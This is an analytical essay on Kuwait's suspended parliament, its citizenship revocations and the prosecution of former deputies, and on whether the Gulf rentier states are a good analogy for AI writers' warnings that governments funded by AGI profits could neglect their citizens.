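Kuwait's system gave deputies good reasons to obstruct the cabinet. They could not form a government, however many seats they won, so they had no programme to carry out or budget to balance. Voters could reward them for securing a pay rise, which the cabinet had to fund, or for forcing a minister to resign. Herb describes "a parliament with no responsibility to govern" blocking a cabinet that nobody had elected. Political parties had no legal status, which made it hard for deputies to reach agreements and keep them.

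The result was frequent upheaval. *Kuwait's Suspended Parliament* (Noh, 2024) counts ten dissolutions of the Assembly since 2006, plus three annulments by the Constitutional Court. Between 2020 and 2024, Kuwait had four elections and ten cabinet resignations.

The government and the Assembly could still agree. In early 2010 the Assembly passed the government's four-year development plan with 53 of 56 votes. It was the first long-term plan in more than 20 years, according to MEED's *Government consensus drives political change in Kuwait*. Deputies also forced through a change from 25 small electoral districts to five larger ones, which they hoped would make campaigns less about neighbourhood favours, the Carnegie Endowment (2007) reports.

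This record doesn't show that giving citizens of a rentier state more power would have ended the deadlock. An elected government might have spent even more on its voters, but it would have had to answer for the deficit, which Kuwait's deputies never did.

### The dissolution of 2024

Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah became emir in December 2023. In February 2024 he dissolved the Assembly for using improper language about him, according to the Amiri Diwan's *Amiri decree dissolves Nat'l Assembly*. The dissolution was constitutional, and in April voters elected a similar Assembly in which the opposition held 29 of the 50 seats. Deputies then tried to influence the choice of ministers before taking their own oaths.

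On 10 May, four days before the new Assembly was due to meet, the emir dissolved it and suspended seven articles of the constitution for up to four years. They included the articles that give the Assembly a share in making laws and require an election within two months of a dissolution, according to the Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait*. He also suspended the article that forbids suspending the constitution. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2024) calls his decision blatantly unconstitutional. Arab News reported that the emir promised a "revision of the democratic process in its entirety".

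Since then the emir and his ministers have made laws by decree. In June 2024 he named a nephew, Sabah al-Khalid al-Sabah, as crown prince without the Assembly approval that the constitution requires. In March 2025 the government regained the right to borrow, up to 30 billion dinars ($97 billion). There was little public opposition. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that many Kuwaitis accepted that the Assembly had worked badly, though the risk of prosecution makes it difficult to tell whether people stayed quiet out of agreement or fear.

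### Citizenship and prison

The government has also stripped many Kuwaitis of their citizenship. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cites estimates of up to 42,000 people, or 2.7% of Kuwait's 1.55 million citizens. Freedom House later put the figure at more than 50,000, which would be over 3%. Besides fraud, officials cite dual nationality as a reason, according to Khaberni (2026), a Jordanian news site.

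The largest group to lose their nationality consists of women who became Kuwaiti through marriage, many of them divorced or widowed. Political opponents and members of tribes linked to the opposition have also lost theirs, but silencing critics can't be the main purpose in most cases. Brian Katulis of the Middle East Institute, an American think tank, told the Foreign Policy Research Institute that the campaign probably also serves to reduce welfare spending, and that it has nationalist support. Because Kuwait pays its citizens generous benefits, it can save money by having fewer citizens, and it no longer has an elected body that can object.

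In August 2026 the government went further with Decree-Law 79, which bars naturalised citizens from voting or standing in parliamentary elections, according to Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026). The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026), published when the cabinet approved the amendments, reported that they also widen the grounds for revoking citizenship. Unlike Qatar, which ended council elections for everyone, Kuwait still promises elections, but it has reduced the number of people who could take part.

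In early September 2026 Kuwait's highest appeal court, the Court of Cassation, sentenced five former deputies to between one and three years in prison. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights (2026), in *Court of Cassation issues prison sentences for large number of MPs*, reports that the charges included challenging the emir's powers, spreading false news and insulting judges. Some of the cases arose from posts criticising a 2023 rule requiring everyone to give fingerprints and face scans. Musallam al-Barrak, for years the biggest vote-winner in Kuwaiti elections, received three years but was abroad. The court also overturned the acquittals of 15 people, 12 of them former deputies, and convicted them without imposing a sentence. Two days later a different court upheld an eight-year sentence for another former deputy, Mohammed al-Mutairi.

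### Pay, benefits and the Assembly's return

Most citizens' pay and benefits seem to have changed little, and Kuwait still has no VAT. The clearest pay cut was for the Assembly's own staff, whom the government moved to the general civil service pay scale in 2025, with a 30% personal supplement. Al-Jarida (2026), a Kuwaiti newspaper, reports that a section head who had earned 4,944 dinars a month, about $16,000, went to court and lost.

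The emir had blamed the Assembly for blocking economic reform, but more than two years after removing it, he has borrowed money and has not made the large cuts to pay and subsidies that deputies had resisted. Fear of a public reaction may restrain a Gulf ruler even when citizens have no votes, as Gray's theory implies. Borrowing also lets the emir put off the decision.

The emir does not appear to have announced a date for the Assembly's return. He promised a committee to review the constitution within six months, but a year and a half later the Foreign Policy Research Institute found that he had not formed one. The four-year limit expires in May 2028, and International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024) warned that the decree left no clear mechanism for restoring the Assembly. The Foreign Policy Research Institute still thinks a return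 likely, after amendments that would make Kuwait's political system more like those of its neighbours.

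## How do writers on AI use the Gulf states, and does the comparison hold?

Several writers on advanced AI treat oil states as an early example of governments that don't need their people's work. They argue that governments will collect less tax from wages and more from AI profits if employers replace workers with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most paid work at least as well as people can. Governments may then depend on AI income as Gulf rulers depend on oil, and lose their reason to listen to citizens.

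The argument contains two predictions, that people will lose political power and that they will become poor. The Gulf monarchies support the prediction about power much better than the one about poverty, since their citizens have little say in government but receive public jobs, services and subsidies.

### Political power and poverty

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. Governments have had to pay attention to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The paper cites Beblawi and Luciani's argument that rentier states depend less on their citizens as a precedent. A state that lived on AI profits might also depend less on its citizens.

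Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that welfare would solve the problem, because a state that supported people who had lost their wages would gain economic leverage over them. Gulf states already have something like this leverage over their citizens, although Gray's account of late rentierism suggests that rulers still have to respond to them. Kulveit and colleagues do warn that people could become unable to afford basic necessities because AI systems might outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, but that competition has little to do with rentier states.

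*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is named for the danger that states and companies will stop investing in people once AGI earns their money for them. Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those organisations' power by voting or revolting. AGI would remove the financial reason, since schools and unemployment benefits would no longer bring a return. People who couldn't earn a living would depend on charity.

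Drago and Laine group Venezuela, Saudi Arabia, Norway and Oman together as states that earn most of their income from resources rather than from their people's work. This grouping is a poor basis for predicting poverty, because Norway is a rich democracy, Saudi Arabia and Oman are monarchies with extensive welfare, and Venezuela's economy collapsed in the 2010s. Norway also doesn't fit the description, since by Drago and Laine's own figures oil supplies only about 30% of its state revenue. They put the Saudi share at 75%, but the Saudi finance ministry's figures for 2025 imply about 55%.

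### Are people in oil states poor?

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. In explaining why governments might neglect people, it makes the strongest claim about poverty, that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty".

This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, both of which the World Bank classes as high-income economies. National income per head includes oil money that may never reach households, but Saudi government spending is also evidence against the claim. The government spent about $153 billion on its employees in 2025. Divided among 19.6 million citizens, that is about $7,800 each, or $21 a day, before any private earnings or free services. Some of the money went to foreign employees, and an average can hide poor families,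 but $21 is still about ten times the poverty line of $2.15 a day that Drago and Laine cite for the Democratic Republic of Congo.

Health is a better test than income for Oman. According to Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), child mortality there fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, about $8,000 a year, but its rate fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine, who quote this comparison, use the phrase "abject poverty" for many rentier states but not for the Gulf. Irwin and colleagues seem to have applied a general point too broadly, though their case for a token tax doesn't depend on it.

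Eibl and Hertog explain the contrast by the threats that rulers face. They expect the rulers of an oil state to keep most of the oil money for themselves unless an organised movement with mass support tries to take over the central government. Rulers then use welfare to win people away from the movement, and oil lets them pay for it without cutting the army. Oman's sultans faced a left-wing insurgency in the 1960s and 1970s, when the country's welfare state began. Eibl and Hertog found that, among oil states worldwide, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in those that had faced such a threat than in those that had not.

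Drago and Laine accept that fear of revolt produced welfare in most Gulf monarchies, but they don't think people could rely on that fear after AGI. Rulers would still have no economic reason to invest in people, and they could return to repression once a threat had passed. AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones might also let them defeat any uprising.

The argument that rulers might return to repression is less convincing than the point about surveillance. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last because cutting them gives opponents a cause, and the Saudi government's quick restoration of allowances in 2017 fits this. But if rulers became generous out of fear, they could stop being generous once technology removed that fear. We can't tell from the Gulf whether they would, since its rulers have never been free of it. In a very rich AI economy, welfare might also become so cheap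 that even secure rulers would keep paying for it.

### Kuwait, the UAE and Qatar as models

Philip Greenspun, an American blogger, draws a more cheerful conclusion from the same comparison in *AI economy terminates as petrostate?* (2026). He imagines an economy in which AI and robots produce everything, and likens it to Kuwait. Rulers there, he says, use the money that elites haven't stolen to house and feed everyone, rather than expelling people whose work they don't need.

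In *Kuwait: a model for a world without work?* (2026), the artist Bryn Barnard, who taught at a school in Kuwait for five years, looks at how a life with little need to work affects people. He calls migrants "the human equivalent of robots" and describes citizens' government jobs as mostly a way of handing out money. Some of his students couldn't tie their own shoes because maids had always done it for them, and many paid migrants to do their schoolwork. He also describes Kuwaitis who used their security to become artists or film-makers, and notes that Kuwait ranked 30th in the 2025 World Happiness Report.

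Barnard's evidence is mostly personal, and his students probably came from richer families than most. He also compares proposals for a basic income of $6,000 to $10,000 a year with Kuwait's GDP per head of $33,000 to $58,000, which measures output, not what citizens receive. He writes little about political power, and he calls Kuwait a democracy with frequent and hard-fought elections, although the emir had dissolved the National Assembly in 2024.

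Sami Mahroum, a researcher on innovation policy, thinks AI could strengthen the Gulf's arrangement. In *How an AI utopia would work* (2019), published by the World Economic Forum, he explains why the UAE welcomed automation while Europeans worried about their jobs. By his figures, citizens made up only 11% of the UAE's labour force, and the desert can't support an ever-growing population, so replacing foreign workers with machines looked attractive. Gulf states already own the main resource and share out the surplus, and Mahroum imagines governments everywhere owning the machines that produce food, clothes and housing. He doesn't discuss how people would control a government that owned so much.

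Jennifer Gordon, a law professor at Fordham University, uses the Gulf as a warning about excluding immigrants from a universal basic income (UBI). A UBI is a regular cash payment to everyone, but most proposals limit it to citizens. In *UBI and Immigrants*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, Gordon argues that such a scheme could make a country resemble Qatar, because citizens would no longer need to take unpleasant jobs and foreigners without the payment would do them. She points out that the American relief payments of $1,200 in 2020 excluded undocumented immigrants, many of whom had to keep working through the pandemic.

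Gordon's comparison works best if machines do only some of the work. If AI did all of it, a country would not need to admit foreign workers, and most of the excluded people would be abroad. Drago and Laine expect this, and warn of "a global caste system based on country of birth". Governments could also remove people from the group entitled to payments, as Kuwait has done by revoking citizenship.

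Writers who propose remedies tend to choose oil economies outside the Gulf as models. *When Capital Buys Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts Norway with Equatorial Guinea. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, reports that the American senator Bernie Sanders cited Norway and Alaska when he proposed that the public own half of each major AI company. These examples make public ownership look more attractive than the Gulf states would, though Gulf governments also own some of the world's largest investment funds.

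### How AI income differs from oil income

AI profits only partly meet Daoud's three conditions for rent, mostly because they don't have to come from abroad or go mainly to the government.

Gulf states sell most of their oil to foreigners, so their revenue doesn't depend on whether their own citizens have money. An AI company that sells mainly at home needs customers who can pay, so it and the government that taxes it have some reason to keep people solvent. Drago and Laine answer that companies could trade among themselves and with governments, so that much of the economy would no longer serve ordinary consumers. This is possible, but the economy would have to change far more than it would for governments to live on AI profits.

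A country that exported AI services would look more like a rentier state, and the Gulf monarchies hope to become such exporters. In *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil*, Zalayat (2026) describes Saudi Arabia and the UAE as betting that AI can replace oil and gas as a source of both growth and regime stability. They still depend on American chips, so they would have less secure control over income from AI than over income from oil.

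The other important difference is who receives the money. Gulf governments own the oil, but private companies own most of the leading AI systems, so other governments would have to tax those companies. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which models the 27 countries of the European Union, explains why this could hurt public finances. Governments tax labour more heavily than capital, so budget deficits grow when automation shifts income from workers to owners. Irwin and colleagues add that multinational companies can move their profits to low-tax countries. Such a government might become weaker while the companies become the real rentiers, a role Drago and Laine also expect AI companies to take on.

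Drago and Laine also argue that AI would be worse than oil because it can't run out. Oil states know that they will eventually need other income, so they have a reason to develop their people's skills. A state living on AI would have no such reason. They link Saudi diversification to better treatment of women. But there is little sign in the Gulf that diversification brings political rights. Dubai diversified without making its ruler accountable, while Kuwait, which diversified much less, had the strongest parliament.

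### Population size

Qatar's oil and gas revenue was about $120,000 per citizen in 2025. The United States would need about $41 trillion a year, more than its whole economy produces, to collect as much for each of its roughly 340 million people. Matching Saudi Arabia's $8,200 per citizen would take about $2.8 trillion, roughly half of what the federal government now collects.

A large country might therefore match Saudi Arabia, but could match Qatar only if AI made its economy several times larger. Steffen Hertog made a similar point before the current debate in *The Case for an Arabian Universal Basic Income* (Project Syndicate), arguing that a generous basic income was unaffordable in the West but feasible in the Gulf. Drago and Laine think that growth fast enough to make one widely affordable will come only with general-purpose robots. Many people could lose their jobs before then, so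 a basic income may be harder to finance during partial automation than under full automation.

### Officials, soldiers and foreign workers

Gulf rulers don't tax citizens' wages, but they do need citizens and relatives to staff the state and its security forces. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky writes in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) that an autocrat's police officers and officials may steal, shirk or conspire, and that the most capable are the most dangerous, so dictators often prefer loyal but mediocre ones. He and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could help autocrats watch these people more closely or replace them.

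Kulveit and colleagues make the same concern central to their argument. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, which gives citizens some protection against their rulers. This protection is already weaker in the Gulf than in many countries, because rulers can bring in outsiders, as Bahrain did in 2011. An automated force would weaken it much further, so in this respect an AI state could leave people with less power than Gulf citizens have now.

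Barnard's comparison of foreign workers with robots is helpful up to a point. The Gulf shows that citizens can do little of the private economy's work for decades without becoming poor. But local-partner rules have given some citizens a share of what foreigners produce. Barnard mentions Kuwaitis who earn large sums as silent partners in businesses that migrants run. Nobody has given ordinary people a similar claim on what AI produces.

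The position of foreign workers suggests a worse outcome. Under kafala, even those who do essential work can lose the right to stay when a job ends, while citizens keep their benefits because of their nationality, whether or not their work is useful. People who lost their jobs to AI would be in the citizens' position only if they had a comparable claim on the state and could defend it.

### Norway and other democracies

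The Gulf monarchies are older than the oil industry, so oil didn't take democracy away from anyone there. Most people who worry about AI already live in democracies, and Norway is the obvious counter-example to the Gulf states. Its sovereign wealth fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine credit Norway's success to a stable democracy and an honest, capable civil service that existed before oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

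Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that the United States and Canada also stayed democratic through resource booms in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse. They are still pessimistic, because few countries are governed as well as Norway and building such institutions takes a long time. Even their best case is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway".

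Norway, the United States and Canada show that a democracy can survive a large income from resources, but not that it can survive when its people's work has little value. Most Norwegian adults work and pay income tax, so their government still needs them, and the same was true of Americans and Canadians during their resource booms. Kuwait is a closer comparison for the second case, since its voters paid almost no tax and still elected a powerful parliament. But they never chose the government, and the emir closed the parliament with little public opposition.

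### Would votes still protect people?

Voters in a democracy would keep their formal power even if their work became worthless. They could elect a government that taxed AI companies, and the police and courts would enforce that tax as they enforce other taxes now. The owners of AI companies rely on the same courts to protect their property. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, adds that almost every developed country already makes large payments to people whose work has little market value, above all the elderly.

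Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI for advice and for drafting laws, and automated policing might make protest useless. A government that didn't need its people's taxes or cooperation would also lose less by restricting their rights. The comparison with the elderly is also limited. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old, whereas the owners of AI companies may never expect to depend on a basic income.

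This reply shows only that votes might lose their force. Automation would be partial for years, and while their work still mattered, voters could secure legal control over AI companies and automated forces. The Gulf offers little guidance on this, because its citizens never had the power to choose or remove a government.

Trammell and Ho compare ways to make payments more secure by giving people control of capital, the companies and machines that earn the income. A basic income gives citizens almost no control beyond their votes. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and can influence companies as a shareholder. "Universal basic capital" would give the shares to citizens directly. The most extreme version would also give people a switch to shut down some of the machines, much as workers can now strike.

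Trammell and Ho use Norway and Alaska as their examples of sovereign wealth funds. They write that such funds give more control to "the citizenry, or at least the state", but the Gulf shows a weakness in this idea, because state control there is very different from control by citizens. Norwegians can vote out the government that sets their fund's rules. Abu Dhabi's funds are also enormous and benefit its citizens, but the ruling family decides how to use them.
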